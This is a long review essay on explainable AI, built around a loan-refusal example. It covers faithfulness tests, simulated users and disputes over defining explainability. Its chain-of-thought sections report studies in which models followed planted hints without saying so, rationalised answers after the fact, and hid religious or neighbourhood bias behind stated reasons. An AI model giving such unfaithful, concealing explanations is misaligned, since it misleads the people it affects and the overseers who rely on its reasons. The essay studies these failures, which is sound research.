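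To counter such effects, Kaur and colleagues borrow ideas from organisations that do dangerous work but rarely have accidents, such as air traffic control. A system could show a doctor similar patients with different diagnoses, or list the inputs that mattered least. Several team members could also review a case separately before discussing it.

*Sensible AI* supports these claims with imagined cases based on press reports and research, and Kaur and colleagues don't claim that sensemaking caused the outcomes. Green and Chen's finding on preliminary decisions gives the claim about retrospection some independent support. The other claims help designers think of things that could go wrong, but designers can't use them to predict how large each effect will be or which will prevail when two conflict.

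*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) also draws on Weick, but it treats plausibility and usefulness for action as criteria that explanations should meet, whereas Kaur and colleagues treat people's readiness to accept a plausible story as a risk to design against.

### Simulated explainees

Testing every new explanation on people is slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to simulate the people. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) first asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting an AI's answers from tables of five attributes, such as the acidity and alcohol content of a wine.

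Students who saw a signed attribution for each attribute all added up the bars, often only the largest ones. Those who saw only how important each attribute was, and not the direction of its effect, used several strategies. Some looked at the importance scores and ignored the wine's values, which is a mistake because an attribute's effect depends on its value. Others became confused and stopped using the explanation.

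The researchers programmed these strategies into a simulated user that remembers earlier cases. It gives more weight to cases that are recent and similar to the new one, and a case's weight falls exponentially with distance, much as in Yang and colleagues' theory. If the remembered refusals have a total weight of 0.8 and the approvals 0.2, the simulated user predicts a refusal with a probability of 80%. The simulated user matched people's decisions better than standard machine learning models did.

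In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim extended the approach to a simulated user that chooses among strategies by weighing the chance of being right against the time needed. They compared it with 340 people who completed 27,600 trials. Participants saw the AI's behaviour summarised as weights, as rules in a decision tree, or as both. Weights helped most with judging wine, where the attributes had roughly linear effects, and rules helped most with mushrooms, where the effects were less linear. People found it harder to change an attribute so that the AI's answer would flip than to predict the answer. They could use the rules while looking at them, but had trouble recalling them later.

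The simulated user reproduced most of these results and fitted people's responses better than four simpler models. The difficulty with recall is also consistent with *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026), which argues that an algorithm's predictability depends on how easily people can form, hold and use a mental model of it, not on how much computation it needs.

Other researchers use AI models as stand-ins for people without trying to reproduce human thinking. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one model to predict another's outputs, with and without explanations, and scores the explanations by how much they improve its accuracy. For example, if accuracy rises from 70% without explanations to 85% with them, the score is 15 percentage points.

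A written explanation can inflate this score by giving the answer away. A simulator that reads "refused because of a missed payment" can predict a refusal without understanding anything. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a stricter test, counterfactual simulation, in which the simulator sees the original input, output and explanation, and then predicts the output for a changed input. After reading the lender's letter, for example, it might have to predict the decision for two missed payments. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) extends this test from classification to longer generated text.

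*ConSim* (2025) gives the explanations to language models that play the part of users. It presents these simulated users as a way to experiment on a much larger scale before running studies with people, not as a replacement for those studies. It also cites earlier work by De Bona and others, in which conclusions from simulated users tended to correlate with those from real ones. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) checks this itself by giving people and language models the same counterfactual test on a subset of GPT-4's explanations. The researchers told the people to predict the AI's answer rather than give their own.

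A simulator can agree with people about which explanation is better without making the same inferences as they do. A language model can read 20 attributions without getting tired or forgetting the first one, so it might rate a long explanation highly when most applicants would give up on it. Yang and colleagues warned in 2022 against using one black box to study the explanations of another. If a neural network stands in for the explainee, nobody knows how far its predictions will hold for new kinds of explanation, and it can't show developers why an explanation fails. The cognitive models do let a developer see which simulated strategy led to the mistake.

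### From mushrooms to loan refusals

People probably combine most kinds of explanation with what they already believe, but Yang and colleagues measured this only for heat maps with two possible answers. To extend their theory to tables or text, researchers would need a measure of how similar two verbal reasons are, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this needs further testing. Their theory also assumes that people can think of their own explanation for each possible answer. People can do this easily for a toaster, but they may be unable to do it for a task they don't understand.

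In the two studies by Bin Rawshan and colleagues, the participants who described their strategies were students with an average age of 22 or 23, and nobody had to consider more than six attributes. The researchers also hid the meaning of the AI's answers by calling mushrooms "Type 1" or "Type 2" instead of edible or poisonous, which made it easier to isolate the effect of the explanation. But according to Chen and colleagues, people's existing beliefs about the task largely determine what an explanation can do for them, and hiding the labels weakens those beliefs. The simulated users might therefore predict a student's response to an unfamiliar table much better than a loan officer's response to a familiar kind of applicant.

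Most of this research also tests whether people can predict the AI, which is a different skill from making good decisions with its help.

The lender could still apply Yang and colleagues' theory simply, by asking refused applicants to guess the reason before they read the letter. If most guess that their income was too low, the letter has to overcome a strong prior and should probably state that their income was in the top band.

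## When the explanation people understand is not what the model does

Suppose the lender uses a neural network that relies mostly on postcodes, as in an earlier example, but its letters still list missed payments and a short time in the job as the reasons for refusal. Many people in the postcodes that count against applicants have missed payments and new jobs, so these reasons fit nearly every decision. A refused applicant understands the letter, keeps up their payments for a year and applies again from the same address. The lender refuses them again because of their postcode.

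If a good explanation has to be faithful, the letter failed from the start, because it didn't describe what the network computed. Jacovi and colleagues count an explanation as successful until the system's behaviour contradicts what the person understood, so by their definition the letter failed only at the second refusal. They leave it to society or regulators to decide how hard someone has to look for such a contradiction. They also don't treat a contradiction as final, because the applicant can ask again and correct the misunderstanding, although by then this applicant has lost a year.

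At the other extreme, the bank could print every weight in the network and the full calculation. This explanation would be perfectly faithful to the model, but the applicant would learn nothing from it.

Both sides doubt that any explanation of a large network can be both completely faithful and readable. Rudin and *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* treat this as a reason not to rely on post-hoc explanations. Jacovi and colleagues reply that people accept explanations from one another all the time without a guarantee of correctness, so an explanation of an AI system only has to pass enough tests.

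### How researchers test faithfulness

Nobody can check a proposed explanation of a network's decision against the true one, so every test of faithfulness is indirect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also requires that a test be able to refute the explanation.

The simplest way to test whether an explanation matches what the model does is to remove inputs. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) describes two widely used measures. Comprehensiveness is how much the output changes when researchers remove the inputs that the explanation names, and sufficiency is how close the output stays to the original when they keep only those inputs.

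The lender's original formula is a useful example because the right answer is known. "Removing" a value here means replacing it with the average applicant's: income band 2, no missed payments and two years in the job. An explanation of the first refusal that cites the missed payment and the short time in the job passes both tests. When those two values are removed, the applicant scores 8 and gets the loan. When only those two are kept, the applicant scores 1 and is refused. The explanation "Your income is too low" fails both tests.

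Removal works less well when a decision has several causes. For example, the applicant in the lowest income band with two missed payments and a new job is still refused if any one of those three values is replaced, so a tester who removes inputs one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. Testing combinations solves this, but the number of combinations doubles with every added input. With text, removing words may also leave a sentence unlike anything in the training data, and the output may then change because the sentence is odd, not because those particular words mattered.

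*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) used removal to test language models' explanations of their own predictions. If a model lists certain words as important for its prediction, removing those words should change the prediction. The test doesn't require access to the model's internals. The results depended on the model, the task and the kind of explanation, and the researchers concluded that people shouldn't trust such explanations in general.

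Another test randomises the model. In 2018, Adebayo and others replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers and found that some methods still produced much the same heat maps. A random network has learned nothing, so those maps can't have shown what the trained network had learned. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) suggests that the measures used to compare the maps may instead have missed a real difference. Kim also worked on the 2018 test. Either way, the test can only rule methods out, because a heat map that changes when the weights change may still highlight the wrong pixels.

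Explanation methods can disagree with each other, as Shapley contributions and sufficient reasons did about the first applicant's income. The faithfulness tests a developer might use to choose between two heat maps of the same photograph can also disagree. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that Parcalabescu and Frank got divergent results when they applied different faithfulness measures to the same data. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* attributes such differences to the assumptions behind each test and regards validating faithfulness as an open problem. Some researchers instead check whether an explanation stays stable when the input or the model changes slightly, but stability does not show that an explanation is faithful, since a method that gave income as the reason in every letter would also be stable.

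Researchers with access to a network can also intervene on its internals. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) removes internal features shared by a language model's written reasoning and its answer, then measures how far the probability of the answer falls. In two Gemma models, the effect shrank in the early-to-middle layers and recovered towards the end, but in Qwen models it stayed about the same throughout. Whether Gemma's written reasoning appears faithful could therefore depend on which layer researchers examine.

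A fall in probability is also weak evidence, because almost any damage to a network can cause one. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) therefore uses interventions that should produce a known answer. If a network computed the lender's score, replacing its internal record of one missed payment with its record of no missed payments should change the output from 3 to 6, which random damage would rarely do.

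*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) takes a similar approach without examining the network's internals. It changes one intermediate value in a problem, uses a program to compute the new answer, and checks whether the model's answer changes to match. A control edit changes the wording but not the meaning. Even so, the measured gap was larger when the researchers counted missing or unreadable answers as failures than when they excluded them.

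Intervening on part of a network can show that the part affects the output, but a researcher still has to decide what it represents. If someone has labelled a feature "missed payments" when it actually responds to postcodes, switching the feature off will still change the decision and seem to confirm the label.

### Reasoning that reads like a person's

A language model can write out its reasons in fluent prose, which makes the problem harder to notice. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) used an early test that cut the text off after each sentence and asked the model for its answer immediately. If further sentences no longer change the answer, the model had probably reached it before writing them. The written reasons may still be accurate, just as a loan officer may decide at a glance and then write down the real reasons.

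Most of the recent measurements use planted cues. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) gave models multiple-choice questions, then asked them again with a hint such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D". Chua and Evans kept the cases where the model switched to the suggested answer. A second language model judged whether the reasoning described the hint's influence, and merely repeating the professor's opinion didn't count.

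Responses from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model (one trained to work through problems at length), described the influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for the ordinary DeepSeek model. The rates for two other reasoning models, from Qwen and Google, were 47% and 68%. Rates were lower for subtler cues. When a black square marked the right answers in a set of examples, responses from the three reasoning models mentioned relying on it in 17–35% of cases. When the user doubted the first answer and asked "Are you sure?", responses from all the models described the influence at most occasionally.

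Chua and Evans suspect that training on human preferences is part of the cause. Such training scores the whole reply, and a tidy argument may score better than an admission that the professor's opinion decided the answer. When they had GPT-4o score pairs of replies, it gave higher scores to the ones that left out the cue. This evidence is indirect because they had no access to the scoring models that developers use.

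Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged that their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with model size.

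Young also scored the cases in a second way, with a keyword search followed by a panel of three other models for the unclear ones. The results for the five hints that consist of text were:

| Hint | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
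| What the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion moves from second-lowest to highest. The keyword search accepted any mention of what the professor believed, whereas Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. A model's apparent faithfulness can therefore depend largely on what counts as an acknowledgment. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 59% in Chua and Evans's professor test, but the figures aren't directly comparable because Young's covers several kinds of hint.

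Another of Young's results matters more to a refused applicant. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time but in their final answers only 28.6% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in its reasoning 93% of the time and never in its final answers. A bank that sent the applicant only the final answer would be withholding the more informative text.

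### Loan decisions with the wrong reasons

Planted hints are artificial, and a model may respond to them differently than to the facts in a real application. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) did not use planted hints and still found signs of after-the-fact rationalisation in 15 leading models. The models seemed to answer according to biases linked to the form of the question, then produce reasoning to support those answers.

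In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden biases in lending. A language model suggested attributes that might affect a decision, and the researchers created pairs of applications that differed in one of these attributes. They reported a hidden bias if the attribute shifted decisions significantly and the reasoning cited it as a reason in no more than 30% of the decisions that flipped.

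In one pair of applications, a single sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. Both applications had the same debt-to-income ratio, but in its reasoning Claude treated the ratio as an insurmountable concern in one and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. Across 2,500 invented applications, Claude approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and its reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the flipped decisions. Five of the seven models in the study favoured women by between 1.5 and 2.8 points, usually without mentioning it. In a test, the study's method detected 85% of the secret biases that a model had been instructed to apply.

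A loan officer who saw only one of Claude's two replies would find it reasonable. The officer would have to compare the two to see that the debt ratio didn't decide the case.

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four small language models on 8,373 real US mortgage applications that lenders had refused. Each model assessed every application twice, with the same finances but different neighbourhood data. One version kept the original neighbourhood, where a minority group was in the majority or heavily represented. The other used a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the altered ones.

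Another model, Mistral-7B, made nearly the same decisions for both versions. But when it refused both, it usually gave more reasons for the one from the minority neighbourhood, so that applicant would have more to put right before applying again. The models had to pick from nine official codes, such as debt-to-income ratio and credit history. Only "other" could refer to the neighbourhood, so a model that relied on the neighbourhood had almost no way to give the true reason. Instructions to avoid bias didn't reliably help, and they widened the gap between the versions in the use of "other", which is the hardest reason to contest.

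### Explanations that still help with prediction

None of this makes written reasons worthless. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, define a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They measure this by

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers correctly predict 70% of a model's answers without its explanations and 80% with them, the gain is 0.1 / 0.3, or 33%, which is the share of the observers' errors that the explanations removed.

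The study tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, most of them real records about subjects such as heart disease and income. Five language models, some of them among the 18, acted as the observers. The gain from the explanations was between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations helped 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more than those of a different model that had given the same answer. This suggests that the explanations contain some information about the model that an outsider can't work out from the answer.

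However, 5–15% of the explanations misled all five observers. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue, and its stated reason was a principle of not actively intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it steered the car into the men.

Some of the errors come from chance, because a model can give different answers to the same question. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) calls existing faithfulness tests unsuitable for self-explanations partly for this reason. Mayne and colleagues estimated that, for one model, Qwen3-32B, an observer who always knew its most likely answer would have achieved a gain of 78%. The explanations achieved 36%, so chance accounts for only part of the shortfall.

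Readers may also misjudge which parts of the reasoning matter. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, had small Qwen models solve mathematics problems, then restarted each solution 50 times from every step to see how often it reached the same answer. In one solution, two sentences about checking for an error looked almost interchangeable, but only the second made a difference, raising the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Capable language models that read the solutions identified the important steps better than a simple baseline, but far less well than the measurements would have allowed.

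*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tools that look inside the model do better, using behaviour that researchers had not planted. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced the errors to one in 30.

They then asked another AI model to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour. Three tools that translate a network's internal activity into readable descriptions gave it no advantage over reading the conversation alone. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour, but almost never linked them as cause and effect. Similar tools have, however, helped researchers uncover behaviour deliberately trained into a model. So an explanation drawn from a model's internals can still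 be no more useful for predicting its behaviour than the conversation alone.

### Concepts that people lack

Even a perfectly faithful explanation has to be in words, and those words may not match the model's concepts. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim start from the premise that machines' concepts differ from people's. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that surprised expert players, and the general idea behind it is still unclear. Schut and others later extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters, so people can learn at least some machine concepts.

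If the premise is right, fitting an explanation to human reasoning can distort it in a way that careful wording won't fix. The lender's network might respond to some combination of income, postcode and time of application that bankers have no term for, and the closest phrase might be "unstable finances". A loan officer who read that phrase would wrongly expect the network to react to a divorce or a gambling debt.

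Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose inventing words for such concepts. They add a new word to a language model's vocabulary and train only the numbers that represent it. One of their words stood for answers that the model would score highly. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely *not* this, the model refused to give one, which showed them something about what the model treats as a bad answer. A new word also reminds people that they don't yet know what it means. By contrast, when researchers found a unit in a network that tracked the sentiment of a text, they called it the "sentiment neuron", a name that hides any differences between what the unit tracks and what people mean by sentiment.

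One objection is that existing words can describe any concept if the description is long enough. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that this may be possible, but compare it to describing a house every time instead of using the word "house". Another objection is that models will come to share human concepts as they improve. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect the opposite once machines outperform people, because people by definition don't yet know how to do what those machines do.

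A follow-up experiment gives some support to the first objection. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven behaviours, such as giving short, flattering or wrong answers. They asked the model what each word meant, then put its description into the prompt in place of the word. On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the target, while long descriptions in ordinary English closed 83%. But people already had names for all seven behaviours, so the experiment didn't show how well English can describe a concept unfamiliar to them.

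It did show that familiar words can be misleading. For a word that stood for one-sentence answers, the model offered "lack" as a synonym. The synonym looked like a mistake, but asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also shortened answers from a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. If a word in a model's explanation can have an effect that no reader would guess, an explanation can be easy to read and still misinform. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* describes the extreme case, in which one network puts an internal state into words and another reconstructs the state from them. The pair could succeed by using words as a private code that no person could follow.

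*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models teach people these concepts in conversation. The model would keep track of what the user knows, offer help without being asked, and introduce ideas just beyond the user's understanding. A chess model could set puzzles that build up to one unfamiliar concept. The lender's system could infer from an applicant's questions that they don't know they are in the top income band, and start by explaining that.

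Kim and colleagues describe several weaknesses in their proposal. Conversation is an inefficient way to find everything that matters about a model, and a deceptive model could use it to mislead. For safety-critical work, they therefore suggest inspecting the model's internals, possibly while researchers question the model about the changes they are making. Evaluation is also difficult because the user's replies shape the explanation, so no two people receive the same one.

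### Simplifications that someone can check

People who define explainability by understanding can reply that every explanation simplifies, even a faithful one, since nobody explains a network atom by atom. The important question is whether anyone can find out where the simplification goes wrong.

This is easy with the lender's original formula. "We refuse anyone who has missed two or more payments" is simpler than the formula and correct for 34 of the 36 combinations it covers. The exceptions are applicants in the top income band with exactly two missed payments and at least four years in the job. An auditor could publish the rule with its exceptions, and nobody would need to know how the score works. For a language model, the measure used by Mayne and colleagues similarly estimates how much an explanation helps and how often it misleads.

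The weakness of such checks is that an explanation can score well by getting most cases right. If an applicant's religion changes four decisions in 100, an explanation that never mentions religion can still predict the other 96. It will score very well but omit the fact that a court would most want to know. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their measure describes the average case and may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst one. Changing only the applicant's religion would reveal the problem, but someone has to think of testing for it. The method used by Arcuschin and colleagues can find only biases that a language model or a person has proposed.

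An experiment could test the two positions against each other. Researchers would take two explanations that predict a network's decisions equally well, one a convenient simplification and the other derived from the network's internals, and compare them on cases where the usual patterns don't hold. For the postcode network, these cases might come from a town where people in the penalised postcodes have clean payment records. If only the explanation derived from the internals still predicted the decisions, the result would support those who insist on faithfulness. Their case would be weaker if the simplification did as well and its errors didn't fall mainly on one group of applicants. The failure of the three tools tested by Karvonen and colleagues is already some evidence against insisting on faithfulness, although those tools could only read the network's activity, not intervene on it.

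To settle the dispute about concepts, researchers need words for behaviour that people can't already name. If a plain English description could replace such a word with little loss, human vocabulary would be adequate. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues came closest with a word for answers to which a stronger model would assign a higher probability. Showing the model examples of such answers generally didn't get it to produce more of them, but training the new word gave the researchers some control.

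## Can one definition serve every audience and make design uniform?

Suppose two research groups test the same heat maps. One group asks users whether they feel they understand the model, and reports that the maps make it more explainable. The other asks users to predict the model's answers, and reports that the maps make no difference. Both reports may be right, because the groups measured different things and called both "explainability". With a shared definition, they would either have run the same test or known that their tests were different.

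A shared definition would also let developers reuse a specification from one product to the next, and let regulators enforce a rule without arguing about what it means. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 specialists in explaining language-processing models. Most thought common definitions were important, especially for newcomers and for wider use in practice. They also complained that they couldn't tell what new regulations required of them. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), which proposes a way to assess and report explanations from AI systems, makes a similar point about design, saying that developers need a clear understanding of what explainability entails.

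### Different questions and different goals

A definition precise enough to test may not suit everyone. If the lender's system counts as explainable only when refused applicants understand their letters, the definition doesn't cover the bank's auditor. A looser definition, such as "people can understand the important factors", covers both, but two testers could disagree about whether the same system meets it. The interviewees wanted shared definitions, but they also wanted explanations tailored to each type of user.

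The philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that looking for a better definition is the right approach. *Against Interpretability* (Krishnan, 2020) argues that words like "interpretability" have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms, so nobody can judge whether a formal definition captures them. People who ask for interpretability also often want something else, such as a decision that is justified or doesn't discriminate. Interpretability is one way to achieve these goals, and people overlook the other ways when they treat its absence as the problem.

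Arcuschin and colleagues used another means, paired loan applications. These revealed that an applicant's religion changed a language model's decisions, and nobody had to understand the network to find this out. Grote takes a similar approach to medicine in *The Allure of Simplicity*, arguing that opacity is a problem only so far as it stops a model from working on new patients or stops clinicians and machines from deciding well together. A hospital might address the first problem by testing the model on patients from elsewhere.

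Krishnan's argument is most convincing when people can check from outcomes whether a goal has been met, which isn't always possible. A loan applicant who uses the GDPR right to an explanation is entitled to an account of the procedure, which proof that the lender treats all religions equally wouldn't provide. Developers who discover that their fish classifier fails on photographs without anglers still have to find out why. Moshkovitz and colleagues mostly want explanations to serve a practical task, but they accept that understanding a model can also be a goal in itself.

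### One sentence with blanks to fill in

One compromise is to agree on the form of a definition and leave the details open, as Chazette and colleagues do with their six variables. The lender would use the same template sentence for the applicant and the auditor but fill in the blanks differently for each, and neither version would have to serve as the general definition of explainability.

Moshkovitz and colleagues call for a simpler approach, in which anyone who proposes an explanation method states what it explains and to whom. Anyone who tests a method on people should specify the task, the stakeholders, what counts as success and which trade-offs matter. They reject a universal benchmark, but their list of open problems includes finding the field's equivalent of ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. The two positions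 are compatible if each task gets its own benchmark.

Results are then comparable only between studies that specify the same audience, aspect of the system and context. Four audiences, five aspects and three contexts make 60 combinations, so 600 papers spread evenly would leave ten for each. Researchers could reduce the problem by agreeing on a few standard cases. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (2025), a review of 65 user studies, partly does this by setting separate design goals for AI novices and data experts. Two audiences may be too few, though, because a loan applicant and a heart surgeon can both be AI novices and still need very different explanations.

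The template also makes explainability depend on someone's understanding, which is one side's position in the older dispute. Rudin would still object to a letter that every applicant understands if it describes a second model instead of the one that made the decision. A seventh blank, for evidence that the information is true of the system, would answer much of that objection. *In Terms of Explainability* already has a similar requirement, that the information be provably correct.

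### How researchers use the word

Few machine-learning papers define explainability formally. Moshkovitz and colleagues examined papers from six editions of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the leading machine-learning conferences, held between 2023 and 2025. They searched the abstracts for words such as "explainable" and "interpretability". A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judged whether each paper mainly claimed to study explainability, which left 617, and answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each. Its answers record what the papers claim, not whether the claims are true:

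| What the paper claims | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| A new method as its main contribution | 77% |
| A concrete practical benefit, such as debugging | 76% |
| A test of faithfulness | 56% |
| A user study | 11% |
| A formal mathematical definition of explainability or interpretability | 11% |

The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88%). Because the sample was so small, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 69% to 97%. Errors matter most for rare features. If no paper contained a definition but the model wrongly credited 12% of them with one, the reported rate would be 12%. The question also covered only mathematical definitions, so a paper that carefully defined explainability in words should have counted as a no.

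The broad pattern is more reliable than the exact figures. A modest error rate could not explain the gap between 77% and 11%, and the researchers found the same pattern at two other conferences, one on computer vision and one on computational linguistics. User studies were more common there, at 19–20%, but formal definitions were even rarer, at 4% or less. The survey left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where researchers test explanations on people more often.

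Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that the field should have decided what its methods were meant to achieve before producing them. They consider the objection that theory also followed practice in deep learning. They reply that deep learning's increasingly accurate predictions were a clear sign of progress, and that explainable AI has no such sign. This is a good reply, but it supports a shared test more than a shared definition. Physicians used thermometers long before physicists could define temperature. Similarly, a measure of how well an explanation helps people predict a model could be useful to researchers who disagree about what explainability is.

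Application papers use the word "explainable" even more freely, often for any model on which an explanation method has been run. Mainali and Weber (2023), in *What's meant by explainable model*, reviewed 187 papers from 2016 to 2022 that applied an AI model to a problem, added a post-hoc explanation method and called the result explainable or interpretable. They counted any experiment on the quality of the explanations as an evaluation, and 81% of the papers had none. Of the 138 papers that used LIME, SHAP or a combination of existing methods, only 19 evaluated the explanations.

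The specialists Dhaini and colleagues interviewed didn't agree on the basic terms either. Seven of the 15 said that "explainability" and "interpretability" were interchangeable. Ten associated explainability with a model's outputs, regardless of its inner workings, and ten associated interpretability with those workings. These groups overlap, so at least two people who called the terms interchangeable still gave one of them a separate meaning.

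That majority usage is close to the oldest of the three ISO/IEC definitions, but it conflicts with Broniatowski's, in which an interpretation gives an output meaning for the user. An engineer who asked for "more interpretability" could therefore receive either a diagram of the network or a plain-language summary for customers. Practitioners used the terms more consistently than academic researchers did, which suggests that people who must deliver a product may settle on a working vocabulary before theory provides one. But fifteen people are too few to establish this, and only 14 of the 94 experts contacted expressed interest in an interview.

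### Choosing methods without a common standard

Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 people, most of them academics. Twenty-four had used feature attribution in the project they described, and between them they named 16 techniques. Some of this variety is reasonable because tasks differ, but respondents often chose a method for practical reasons. Eighteen cited ease of implementation or good documentation, 16 cited popularity, and 10 cited rigorous research.

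Fifteen respondents said they hadn't known how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight hadn't checked whether theirs were correct, but 26 said the explanations had helped at least moderately. An unchecked explanation could still help, since a developer may follow a doubtful heat map to a real fault in the data and then confirm the fault separately. But people who found explanations useful may also have been more willing to answer the survey, and earlier research found that practitioners can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand.

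The specialists in language processing were less satisfied, and 11 of the 15 told Dhaini and colleagues that their methods were not sufficient for their goals. Some of their difficulties had little to do with definitions, such as slow programs, poorly maintained software and the size of large language models. In another case, an engineer with no medical knowledge was trying to interpret explanations for medical texts. Even a perfect definition of explainability would not have helped that engineer, although a template with a blank for the addressee might have prompted someone to consult a doctor.

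### What 330 design principles have in common

Researchers could disagree about the definition and still give designers much the same advice. To find out whether they do, Hughes, Jia and colleagues collected 35 papers published before November 2023 for *Design Principles for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2026). They split any recommendation that contained more than one idea and sorted the resulting 330 principles into 43 groups, or codes.

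Most codes applied to several fields and to both experts and laypeople. The most common advice about the character of an explanation was to make it adaptable to the user (15 principles) and appropriately simple (13). Nine principles were that designers should ask whether, or to what extent, an explanation is needed. Krishnan would probably agree with this advice.

Some of this apparent convergence comes from how the principles were sorted. One researcher developed the codes with help from colleagues, and an outsider then independently assigned the 330 principles to those codes. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect. That is respectable for 43 options, but the two differed over basic matters such as what counts as feature importance. Hughes and colleagues expect that other researchers would find different categories in the same data.

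Sorting principles into categories can also remove what makes them useful. Fifteen of the 330 principles come from Wang and colleagues, whose framework connects each bias to a display that might counter it. In the new scheme, their advice to avoid confirmation bias falls under "Types of Bias", and their advice to show attributions for several outcomes falls under "Examples of Combined Explanation". A designer who reads the summary can't see which display might counter which bias.

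Designers can agree on general principles and still produce different designs. Simplicity and traceability are both among the principles, but one bank might send a single sentence and a telephone number to keep its explanation simple, while another might send the whole calculation to make it traceable. Hughes and colleagues recognise such trade-offs and give the example of an emergency system, in which a timely explanation may matter more than a traceable one. They call for guidance on which qualities a given situation requires and how to measure them.

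Their main conclusion is that human-centred explainable AI is not a technique but "a design process to support users' understanding of an AI system". Explanations emerge from people's interactions with the system, and they should have at least one of ten characteristics:

- adaptable
- appropriately simple
- traceable
- interactive
- time sensitive
- accurate
- consistent
- controllable
- conversational
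- understandable

This definition suits the varied design advice, since a process can lead to a different result in each project. It is less suitable for a contract. Accuracy is only one of the ten characteristics, so a false letter could still have two others, simplicity and consistency. An inspector could check whether the lender consulted applicants while designing the letter, but the definition sets no standard for the letter itself.

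The balance of the principles is also surprising for a self-described human-centred field. The largest share, 42%, concerns the content and justification of explanations, while 16% concerns human factors such as users' knowledge and biases, and another 16% concerns the design process.

### Goals that share a name

Designers who agree on a principle may still mean different things by it. *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* (2026) examines the goals that researchers set for explainable AI, such as trust, fairness and robustness, and finds that one label can refer to several properties. "Robustness", for example, may describe the AI system or the method that explains it. A lender's network could handle unusual applicants well while its explanations changed with every trivial edit to the application.

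The paper classifies each goal by what purpose it serves, what justifies it and what must have the property, which may be the system, the explanation method, the explanation, the people involved or an institution. Fairness belongs mainly to the system. If the lender's network penalises certain postcodes, a better letter may expose the unfairness, but to remove it the lender has to change the network or how it uses the network.

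Goals also depend on one another. Trust and accountability, for example, rely on more basic properties such as faithfulness and robustness. The paper therefore advises a team to start with its purpose and work backwards to the requirements. The team then checks whether each requirement has a clear definition, a mathematical form, a working method and a test, and turns whatever is missing into a research task.

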